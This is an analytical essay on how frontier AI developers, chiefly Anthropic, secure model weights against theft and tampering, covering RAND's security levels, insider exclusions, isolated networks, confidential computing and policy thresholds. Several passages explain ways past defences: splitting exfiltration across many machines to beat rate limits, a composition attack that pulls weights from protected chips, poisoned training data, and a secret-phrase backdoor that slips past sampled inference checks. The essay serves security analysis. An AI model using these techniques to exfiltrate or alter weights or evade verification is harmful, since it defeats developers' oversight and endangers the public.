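The calculation also assumes that data can leave by only one route. Suppose a developer runs its model on 1,000 groups of machines, each with a full copy of the weights and its own limit of one megabyte per second. An attacker who controls all of them can copy a different thousandth of the weights from each and finish in about 17 minutes. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the combined rate, but replies to paying customers use some of the same capacity. At about four bytes of text per token, a combined limit of one megabyte per second allows 250,000 tokens per second,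 enough for only 5,000 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each.

A developer can therefore impose a tight limit much more easily on a model it keeps for its own researchers than on a popular chatbot. This helps deferred pledges somewhat, because the first model able to automate AI research may well spend months in internal use. It helps less if the developer then sells the same model to millions of people.

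A state can also avoid the limit. A technician paid by the state can walk out with a drive, and its hackers can attack the equipment that enforces the limit, which is a good reason for RAND's SL4 benchmark to require limits built into hardware. Still, the limit forces an attacker who uses the network to stay hidden for longer or break into more machines, and either raises the risk of discovery. Anthropic also found that to set a limit, it had to find out where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect intruders. It regarded the limits as preparation in case it might have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

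### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic also runs Claude on machines that belong to other companies. It requires these partners to match its own controls, including access approval, separate systems, audit logs and protection against their insiders. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably still in breach of ASL-3, because it had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. With an executive's backing, such a team could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

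Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 applied to every environment in which the company deployed its models, including the cloud. He later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in version 2.2 addressed Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, also thought that exclusion put the scenario out of scope. The dispute was therefore over whether someone who works for Amazon can be an Anthropic insider.

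The exclusion applies to insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that could include a technician in a cloud company's data centre. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US agency CISA that seemed to support a broad reading. People with authorised access also pose much the same problem whoever employs them, and a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

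Habryka replied that the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and that the policy defines insiders in a footnote to that phrase. None of the five to fifteen people he had consulted shared Karnofsky's reading. He argued that if outsiders become insiders once they have the machines, Anthropic could send its weights to a competitor's chief executive and still comply. He was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

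The number of people the exclusion covers depends heavily on how it is defined. Habryka had expected 50 to 100, and estimated that the broad version covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky rejected the larger figure because he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, few of whom work for partners. He had asked around but still did not know why the policy referred to the systems instead.

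That clarification narrows the broad reading but also makes it a weaker defence. If only people with authorised access count as insiders, most of the cloud companies' managers and technicians are outsiders, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic had this protection and met the standard, though he stressed that the decision was not his. He thought that people who could reach the machines but had no authorised access would find it quite hard to extract the weights. That may be true, but it depends on how well the controls work, and Clinton declined to discuss specific partnerships.

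Habryka has the better case on the wording, but the practical danger he described is smaller. He estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within the next year. When a critic pointed out that the theft would be a serious crime against a customer, Habryka answered that Volkswagen had taken a comparable risk when it cheated on emissions tests. He also said Anthropic could reasonably leave large American competitors out of the promise if it said so clearly.

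The definition makes no difference to the promise for state attackers, because ASL-3 excludes anyone a foreign government has recruited, whoever employs them. But the number of people with access greatly affects a government's chance of recruiting one. If, for illustration, an intelligence service had a one-in-a-thousand chance of recruiting any given person who could take the weights, its chance of getting at least one would be about 7 percent with 75 such people and about 92 percent with 2,500. Good controls on the cloud machines lower the latter chance by reducing the number of people who could do anything useful with their access.

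Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer definition in the next version of the policy. He also concluded that so much specific detail was unlikely to be a good idea, and Anthropic moved away from it in its 2026 rewrite.

### Anthropic's admission in August 2026

More than a year after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still excluded roughly the same attackers from the scope of its protections. Faisal reported that in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, the company described sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). By then it was protecting Mythos 5, a much more capable model than Claude Opus 4.

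Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to reach that level. Its claim about itself deserves more trust than its claim about its rivals, because it can't inspect their networks and has an interest in not being the only company that falls short.

The admission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original reason for leaving states out, which was that an ASL-3 model would add little to the harm they could do. If Anthropic still believed that about Opus 4, security that ignored states would be good enough for the model. Anthropic may have changed its mind about what a state could do with such a model, or it may now hold itself to a stricter standard than the model's risk requires. Either way, it no longer treats protection against states as something only future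 models need.

The change seems to have come within a few months. In its summary for February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed controls on weight theft under only one of its four dangers, the production of known chemical and biological weapons by people with limited resources. For automated research, it listed monitoring models' abilities and checking for dangerous goals. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) found that cybersecurity was the largest single reason for the changes in the August edition, including those to the appendix on weight security. Hacking is a more natural reason to worry about governments than amateur weapon-making is, because intelligence services already have the staff to use a stolen hacking model immediately.

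### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how well the two developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully" at SL3.

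Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't help Anthropic much, because lack of access makes an outside rating less precise without making it obviously too harsh. Reviewers outside a company presumably have to rely on published documents, interviews and whatever they can see from the internet. They may rate its security too low because they can't give credit for secret defences, or too high because they can't see the exceptions, badly configured servers and unanswered alarms.

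Anthropic's own documents suggest about the same level. Its ASL-3 standard doesn't require protection against lone employees with access to the weights, so a company that only met the standard would be just below SL3, where the reviews put Anthropic. Anthropic may have gone beyond the standard, but in August it still called such insiders out of scope.

The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Its High controls don't specify an attacker, so outsiders can't check the rating against a published standard. The evidence for placing OpenAI near SL3 comes mainly from Rosen and the two unnamed sources. The rating is plausible, given that Anthropic believes no frontier developer has adequate security, but outsiders have less reason to be confident in it.

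RAND's descriptions of the attackers give a rough measure of how far security falls short. A fair reading of its OC3 class is ten people working for four months, or a little over three person-years. A standard state operation involves thirty times as much work, and a three-year top-priority campaign about 900 times as much. Adding hackers brings diminishing returns, so the standard state operation isn't thirty times as hard to stop. A developer at SL3 should still expect a routine state operation to have a good chance of success, unless the experts who thought SL3 measures sufficient against everyone are right.

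Rosen said better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, noted that these measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

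Rosen also wanted the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, because some of the information they need is available only from the government. If US intelligence knew that a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated one of Anthropic's suppliers but didn't tell the company, Anthropic could spend heavily on securing its own network and still buy the compromised equipment.

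## Whether state-level security can be built in time

Moving from roughly SL3 to SL5 will probably take until at least 2028, and AI systems that can automate research may arrive before then. It is less clear whether developers can reach SL4 in time. Most of its parts exist and RAND never called it impossible, but no developer has published a date for reaching it. Anthropic has said the most about its preparations, and on its own schedule it could finish the main security work several months after AI systems can automate research.

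### What a developer would have to build

RAND's 2024 benchmarks cover both levels. The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only the parts of SL5 that a company has to plan years in advance, so it is a good guide to what will cause delays.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on outgoing data | No outside connection for weights that aren't serving customers | Ways of doing AI research on such a network |
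| Chips | Confidential computing, "when available" | Chips that protect weights from their own host computer and from physical attack | New chip designs |
| Buildings | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the weights | Shielded rooms built to intelligence agencies' rules | A data centre of this kind |
| Staff | Advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material | Government background checks |
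| Suppliers | Audits of the code inside hardware; verifiable records of how software was built | Only in-house or extremely reliable sources | Cooperation from suppliers and access to government programmes |

In the draft design, researchers work on a network with no link to the internet. The network contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that hold the most capable models and run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. All work that touches the weights directly, including training the model, running it and studying its inner workings, happens in an enclave. A narrow connection with a speed limit built into hardware carries the model's answers out.

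Governments have used isolated networks for decades, so isolation needs little new equipment. The difficulty is fitting AI research into such a network. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves, so staff have to move large files between them on encrypted drives. If a company trains one model at several sites and combines their results every ten seconds, relying on one courier a day would cut the number of daily exchanges from 8,640 to one. Thiergart and colleagues mention training with daily exchanges as a speculative possibility. They have not settled whether any long-distance link, however well encrypted, can be safe enough against a state.

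Their network also contains nothing that the public can reach, so it would protect a model that a company keeps for its own research, but not copies that serve customers. RAND likewise exempted weights in production use from full isolation, and said that companies needed more research and development before they could serve customers at SL5. For now, a developer that wants SL5 for a model cannot sell access to it.

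### Chips that protect weights in use

A chip must decrypt a model's weights before calculating with them, and an attacker who controls the surrounding computer may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next strategic step for weight security. In mid-2024 they considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

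By March 2026 the protection was commercially available but incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues found that the memory barrier on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. An attacker who compromises that processor can therefore get past the barrier without attacking the AI chip. The draft calls for chips that enforce the barrier themselves and resist physical tampering wherever the weights are unencrypted.

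Even a chip that runs only approved operations can leak its model's weights. Suppose one approved operation multiplies the weights by an input and another returns the result. If an attacker sends an input that is zero everywhere except in one position, the result is a column of the weights. The attacker can get the whole table of weights by repeating this for every position. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two possible defences. The chip could refuse any sequence of operations that the developer hasn't approved, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer could merge small operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks the weights. Merging doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

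Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, and the features take years to develop. A developer that waits until its model has crossed a threshold to ask for them will get them at least one chip generation too late. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

### Buildings, staff and suppliers

The draft bases its building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle secret material. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and a pair of interlocking doors stops anyone from following an employee in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, which rules out video calls. Metal shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, which an attacker outside could use to work out what the machines are doing. The racks that hold the best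 models have their own shielding of 100 decibels, enough to cut a signal's power to one ten-billionth.

Builders know how to make rooms like this, but nobody has built a frontier AI data centre to the same standard. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the security levels, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. The company would also have to certify its own building, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much that certificate would be worth compared with a government's.

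Vetting has a similar weakness. Employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would recheck them every 13 to 18 months, with the shortest intervals for the most sensitive jobs. But the company could use only sources legally open to a private employer. If an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, the FBI may know, but the company probably can't find out. Close monitoring of staff may also conflict with privacy laws in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The task force also hasn't agreed on how to vet people who aren't US citizens.

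A company can X-ray hardware, test samples and look for counterfeits, but the government controls some of the best supply-chain protection. The US runs a programme of trusted chip factories and certifies its own, stricter grade of network encryption equipment. Private companies can generally use these only as government contractors or with official cooperation. Nevo adds that the government has held back some of its anti-tampering technology because the technology is sensitive.

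Training data is also a supply-chain problem, because an attacker can plant text that teaches a model hidden behaviour. The draft has companies hold outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker and that protection needs a research breakthrough. A company could still prevent the theft of its weights without solving this problem, because the threat is tampering.

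Most of the work on networks and buildings needs money and an early start. The chips need new engineering, and vetting staff to guard against the most capable attackers probably needs a government.

### "Currently not possible"

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every measure in place. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But it excluded measures from the benchmark if they needed novel research or their feasibility was unknown. The main obstacle in 2024 was therefore that nobody had built the necessary products and facilities, a problem that time and money can solve.

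When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it argued that the strong protections in its earlier policy might prove impossible without collective action. It quoted RAND's judgement on SL5 to illustrate the scale of the challenge. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said that standards like SL5 weren't currently possible.

Anthropic's policy, however, recommended security of roughly SL4, and RAND did not reach the same conclusion about SL4 as it did about SL5. It warned that SL4 requires much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below, and that companies may have to change how they set up data centres. Those are reasons to expect SL4 to be expensive and slow to achieve. A company that cites the SL5 finding to explain why it can't promise SL4 is relying on a finding about a much harder standard.

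Some of the finding does apply to SL4. RAND's warning about internet-connected systems refers to any determined and capable state, not just one running a top-priority campaign, and a company at SL4 would still serve customers over the internet. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which was not ready in 2024 and still has gaps.

Anthropic could also reply that it had SL5 in mind because SL4 doesn't cover top-priority campaigns. But then its own recommendation is too weak, and it should have recommended a higher level and explained that nobody can reach it yet. If SL4 is enough, the impossibility of SL5 doesn't matter.

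The finding also supports a different remedy from the one Anthropic emphasised. RAND thought companies would need help from government security agencies, whereas Anthropic argued for collective action, mostly because of rivals that carry on with weaker protections. An agreement among rivals would reduce the competitive disadvantage of slow, secure research, but it would not give any of them staff with security clearances or secret information about foreign spies.

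### Estimates of the lead time

RAND gave no schedule for reaching SL4 or SL5, saying only that some of the work for SL5 "may require years". It advised that companies should normally finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but that a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start on the slowest measures immediately, alongside the easier ones. That exception applies to a developer at SL3 that might need SL4 or SL5 by 2027.

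In 2025 Nevo thought that if US national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do it. He proposed a government-led sprint of two to three years. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them, and lead to full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and companies would help operate them. The aim was to have the tools ready. The government could then require companies to use them, pay companies to use them, or let companies decide.

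Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force has about a hundred specialists, including engineers from AI companies. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. That figure is best treated as a rough guess, but it isn't very different from the others.

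The task force also wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The six months applies only to a company that has already built the rooms, bought the right chips and set up the vetting. A company that had done none of this would need longer.

The main change since 2024 is that engineers now have a design and a target date for a level of security that RAND then called impossible. According to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. No one has shown that a frontier developer can do its normal work in one.

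The problem has also grown beyond weights. In a later report, RAND extended its five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind better models. Companies can keep weights in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so they are far harder to contain. A state that failed to steal a model might still learn enough to build its own sooner.

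### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Anthropic's main public effort towards this kind of security began with a list of possible "moonshot" projects. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old targets from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, preserves the list set on 19 February. The most ambitious project was a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Others included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's life, and trials of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs and of a system in which even Anthropic's researchers never handle raw weights. The company planned to start one to three projects by 1 April and aimed for each to produce a working answer to its main questions within six months.

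The list was well chosen because it covered most of what a company would need to find out before committing to SL4. In April Anthropic announced two projects. One was the mock environment, and the other, which hadn't been on the list, was a technique for checking that a model's outputs come from the right weights. Anthropic did not select the studies of confidential computing or vetting, though it may be pursuing both elsewhere.

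The first phase of the mock environment was to produce a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that the people involved could work on general security improvements, which the company judged would do more for safety. This was probably right, since a company that still has exceptions in its existing controls gains more from removing them than from simulating an isolated network. But the delay also shows how few people can do this work. If the same engineers have to fix current weaknesses and design future defences, a company can't do both quickly, even when a threshold is approaching.

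In the same update, Anthropic wrote that its early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, a period in which it said powerful AI might be developed. Isolation is central to SL5, and SL4 requires a milder form of it for stored weights. Anthropic therefore thought that the models that most needed protection might arrive before one of the main protections was ready. It presented this as a first impression and continued the project to get a firmer answer.

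On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built the prototype, listed the controls it would need, and gone beyond the goal by starting to install some of them in its real systems.

However, it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". The February, April and May versions of the goal had all included them. Leaving them out makes the prototype much less informative about state attackers, because a network with no outside connection is most exposed to people who can walk up to the machines. It also removes part of the productivity cost that the project was supposed to measure, because researchers who test their software in a simulated isolated network from their usual desks don't have to leave their phones at the door or work in pairs.

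In its October update, Anthropic gave no timeline for a full version and did not say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible. It did say it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is a sensible place to start, because running a finished model requires fewer people than research does and the software changes less. Nevo proposed the same order for government pilots.

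Some of the physical work has moved to another goal. On the same day, Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its list of general improvements because it is building more of its own data centres. It aims to complete only "a strong majority" of that list by July 2027, so it could meet that goal with important physical work unfinished.

As Williams and Freund pointed out, Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress. The archive reduces this problem, because anyone can compare the October report with the original wording and see what is missing.

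### Inference verification

The other project addresses tampering. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might leave the weights where they are and alter them, or replace them with a modified copy, so that the model sabotages research or serves the attacker's aims. Anthropic wanted a way to prove that a given output came from a specific set of weights. It first called this "provable inference" and later "inference verification", because there are several ways to get the same assurance and not all of them involve a proof. (Inference is the process of running a trained model.)

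A cryptographic signature on a model's output shows whether anyone changed the text after the model's machine signed it, but not whether the machine was running the right model. The simplest way to check that is to have a separate, trusted machine rerun a sample of requests with the approved weights and compare the results.

Suppose the trusted machine reruns 1 percent of requests, and an altered model gives detectably different answers to 500 requests in total. The chance that the sample misses all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. If the attacker made the model misbehave only once, in reply to a secret phrase, the chance of a miss would be 99 percent. A stricter check could compare the numbers the model computes for each word, which differ slightly whenever the weights do. But it would have to tolerate the tiny differences that also arise between machines.

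By October Anthropic had a prototype that checked outputs from its production systems against a specific set of weights, and the company was signing all model outputs in its internal traffic. The signatures had caught one fault, which was harmless and extremely rare. This is mild evidence that the signing works, but it doesn't show that signing would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

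Verification does little to stop theft, because copying the weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. It could help only if a thief tried to get around the limits on outgoing data by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's replies, because a rerun would show that the approved model would not have chosen the altered words. Verification also can't detect hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model before Anthropic approved the weights. The project is valuable mainly because RAND's levels don't cover tampering, but its success brings Anthropic only slightly closer to SL4.

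### The cost to research

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow people down. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which some considered very useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and harmful. RAND itself suggested that well-designed interfaces could let many people use a model without being able to copy it.

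The security measures will slow some work more than others. In the task force's design, nobody may write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A programmer who can now test a change in five minutes could try 96 changes in an eight-hour day, but only eight if testing and signing the code took an hour each time. Most engineers could avoid this delay by using the model through an interface from outside the enclave. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights themselves, so the rule would slow some safety research more than product development.

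Strict security might slow automated research less than research done by people. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for a company whose models generate and run their own experiments. The experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves, and the strongest model could write plans for weaker models to carry out there, so that little data has to leave the enclave. AI agents also don't have to travel to a secure building or be escorted by two colleagues. As they take over more of the work, a secure building may hold back research less than it would today, which weakens the argument that state-level security is impractical for a company racing to automate its research.

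The unpublished productivity figures from Anthropic's prototype could settle some of these arguments. Other companies have to make the same decision and would learn a lot from even a rough number.

### AI tools for defenders and attackers

AI may shorten some of the work. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons filters with the human participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human in 23 and tied in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early.

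These attacks targeted filters, and breaking into a guarded network takes many more steps. Still, a defender that can run a thorough attack every two days instead of every few months will find weaknesses much sooner, and so will an attacker with a similar system.

Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner than defenders. Attackers can use a new tool immediately, whereas defenders have to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with other teams and install changes on critical systems. Suppose both sides find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker uses it the next morning, but the defender needs three weeks to test and install a fix. Better AI could cut the time to find the flaw from a month to an hour without shortening those three weeks.

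Leading AI developers have one advantage over other defenders. They can use their best models for months before anyone outside gets access, and search their own code for flaws that less capable tools would miss. The advantage disappears if a state steals the model or has an equally good one, and it doesn't help against a bribed employee.

AI also can't shorten a project below the time its slowest part takes. Suppose state-level security takes 24 months of construction, chip deliveries and vetting, followed by 12 months of software work. If AI makes the software work five times as fast, the total falls from 36 months to 24 + 12/5 = 26.4 months. If the company was already doing the software work during construction, speeding it up doesn't change the finish date.

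### The calendar for 2027 and after

Anthropic's roadmap of October 2026 and the task force's target can be set against each other by date.

| Date | Event or target |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic aims to have central records of critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats |
| Early 2027 | Earliest time at which Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate top research teams |
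| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic aims to have completed a strong majority of its security improvements |
| May 2028 | End of the longer period for which Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible |
| 2028 or 2029 | The SL5 Task Force aims to have made SL5 achievable |

If "early 2027" means January to March, automated research could arrive three to six months before the deadline for the main security improvements, and nine months to three years before SL5 is achievable. The table omits SL4 because Anthropic has set no date for it.

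Anthropic named several goals that it expected to have met by the time its AI could automate research: the moonshot projects, automated attacks on its own safeguards, automated investigations of misuse, the records of AI development, audits of its models' behaviour, and proposals for policymakers. Neither this list nor the plan for automated research in Anthropic's current policy includes the general security improvements. The company could therefore meet every goal it named and still be partway through the work that would make its weights harder to steal.

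A fair defence of this schedule is that security improves piece by piece, so much of the list should be in place before July. Early 2027 is also the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for automated research, not its central estimate. If automated research arrived in the middle of 2028, Anthropic would have had a year to build on the improvements. That might be enough for much of SL4 if the company had prepared the slow parts in advance. It would probably not be enough for SL5, and planning around a late arrival would leave Anthropic no margin if its earliest date turned out to be right.

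Two years is at the short end of Nevo's range of lead times. On that timescale, Anthropic would have had to start in March 2025 to have state-level security by March 2027. That month, it published version 2.1 of its policy and left the details of ASL-4 to "a future update".

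## What happens when a threshold is reached before the defences are ready

A developer whose model crosses a threshold before its defences are ready can stop training, delete the weights or lock them away, use a temporary substitute for the missing defences, keep the model from the public, redefine the threshold, or rewrite the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have used most of these options since 2025, but neither has announced that it deleted a model because it couldn't protect the weights.

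| Response | Weights that already exist | The next model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Still exposed | Nothing to steal yet |
| Delete the weights | Safe, unless a copy survives somewhere | Exposed if training continues |
| Lock the weights away, unused | Much safer, though someone could still reach the vault | Exposed if training continues |
| Interim measures | As safe as the measures are good | The same, if they cover training too |
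| Withhold release | Still exposed, on fewer machines | Exposed from the first saved copy |
| Redefine the threshold or rewrite the pledge | No change | No change |

### Why withholding release does little against theft

Training software saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. A thief can take one of these copies months before the model is announced. If a state has a 2 percent chance each month of stealing a model that serves customers, its chance over six months is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. A developer that withholds the model needs fewer copies on fewer machines. This might halve the monthly risk and bring the six-month total down to about 6 percent, though most of the attacks that work against a model in service would still work.

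A state also has more reason to steal a withheld model, because it can't get access any other way. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warned against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and its own internal use. One of its examples was Claude Mythos, whose weights Anthropic had by then held for four months without releasing the model to the public.

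A developer that deletes the weights keeps its data, code and staff, and can train the model again once the defences work. Retraining may be cheaper by then. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a $200 million run would cost about $67 million a year later. Locking the weights away is cheaper still. The company could encrypt them, split the key between several people and put the drives in a vault. The main drawback of both options is that nobody can use the model in the meantime.

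### The clauses in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, included a fairly detailed plan for this situation, but only for ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but be faster or simpler to install. For security, the policy gave the example of storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights.

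Anthropic would also stop training any model as capable as the one it couldn't protect. Staff would compare the new model with the old one during training and pause the run once the new one was as capable. Missing misuse filters would not stop the run, because Anthropic considered meeting the security standard enough for training to continue. This is the right priority, because a spy can steal a model that is still in training, before the public has any chance to misuse it.

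When Anthropic tested whether a model was safely below a threshold, it left some margin in case someone stole the model within months and improved it past the threshold.

The clauses had weak points. The two people who could approve a substitute also decided whether the company met the standard, and Anthropic set no deadline beyond acting "promptly". It also expected deletion to be rarely needed. If it used its right to lower its requirements because a rival did less, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

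A larger problem for protection against states was that the clauses on interim measures, deletion and pausing all referred to ASL-3. Only the general rule against training or deploying a model without the required safeguards covered ASL-4. If a test in late 2025 had shown that a finished model had already reached the higher research threshold, AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have had a model it was not supposed to have trained. It would have had no written standard for that model and no instructions about what to do with the files. If it had applied the ASL-3 clauses by analogy, any interim measure would have had to stop state attackers. Very few measures can do that for a model in daily use, so Anthropic would probably have had to lock the weights away or delete them.

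### Appendix A of version 3.4

In its 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic dropped its rules on deleting weights, storing them temporarily and pausing a training run when the new model overtakes an unprotected one. Version 3.4 has no such rules. Its remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A and depend on what Anthropic's rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
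| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival at that level has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
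| Several companies are close, and some have weak protection | Nothing specific | No |
| The evidence about rivals is unclear | To use its best judgement | Only if it decides that one of the first two situations applies |

"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research. Neither firm promise would therefore cover a model that could replace scarce weapons experts but not Anthropic's researchers, even though Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such a model.

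The promise in the first row is stronger than withholding release. It covers development as well as deployment, and it applies when a highly capable model is imminent, so Anthropic could act before there was anything to steal. But the duty to delay depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. If a foreign government stole the model and gave it to a company in its own country, Anthropic might lose that lead and no longer have to wait for the security that was supposed to prevent the theft.

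Anthropic judges which row applies, and has warned that in many cases it will not have enough information to know. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. But if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring this extra approval makes sense because that argument is the one most likely to tempt a company to carry on.

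Outside reviewers can criticize Anthropic publicly but can't stop it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A third party reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

Anthropic can always do more than the appendix requires. Since version 3.1, it has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It used that freedom in November.

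### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Under the new version, ASL-3 no longer had to protect the weights against employees with access to them. Critics could argue from the timing that Anthropic lowered the standard because its security fell short of the old one.

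Anthropic described version 2.2 as a revision to a footnote, so the clauses on interim measures and deletion should already have applied under version 2.1. Under that wording, if its defences against insiders were inadequate, Anthropic would have had to find an equally strong substitute within days or delete its best model just before the launch. Changing the footnote removed that possibility.

Anthropic answered that the dangers at the ASL-3 thresholds did not justify protection against these employees. That may be right and the charge may still be true, because a company can discover good reasons to drop a requirement just when it finds it can't comply. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating that its controls also met the old wording. Without that statement, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistaken requirement or abandoned one it couldn't meet.

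### The revised thresholds of 2026

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, as The Next Web reported, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model that cut a weapons project from three years to one would meet the old threshold, but it would not meet the new one if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist.

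Anthropic said it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more precise, since almost any good research tool helps significantly in some sense. Mowshowitz thought this wording described a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now ignore other ways a model could help build a new weapon.

The change had a practical effect by August. Anthropic had found that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers, which would have made it much harder to deny that they had crossed the old threshold. Crossing it would not have forced Anthropic to stop, but the company would have had to discuss in its Risk Report whether it met the matching recommendation, roughly SL4, and probably to admit that it did not. The new text avoided this admission, though the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording for that reason.

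A year of 81-fold growth in effective scale could meet the research threshold in version 3.4 but would have fallen far short of the one in version 2.2. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth in one would be 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 for the threshold. In version 3.4's example, doubling the pace of growth in the same way gives only 81-fold growth. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the older one includes a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run and the newer one is only an illustration.

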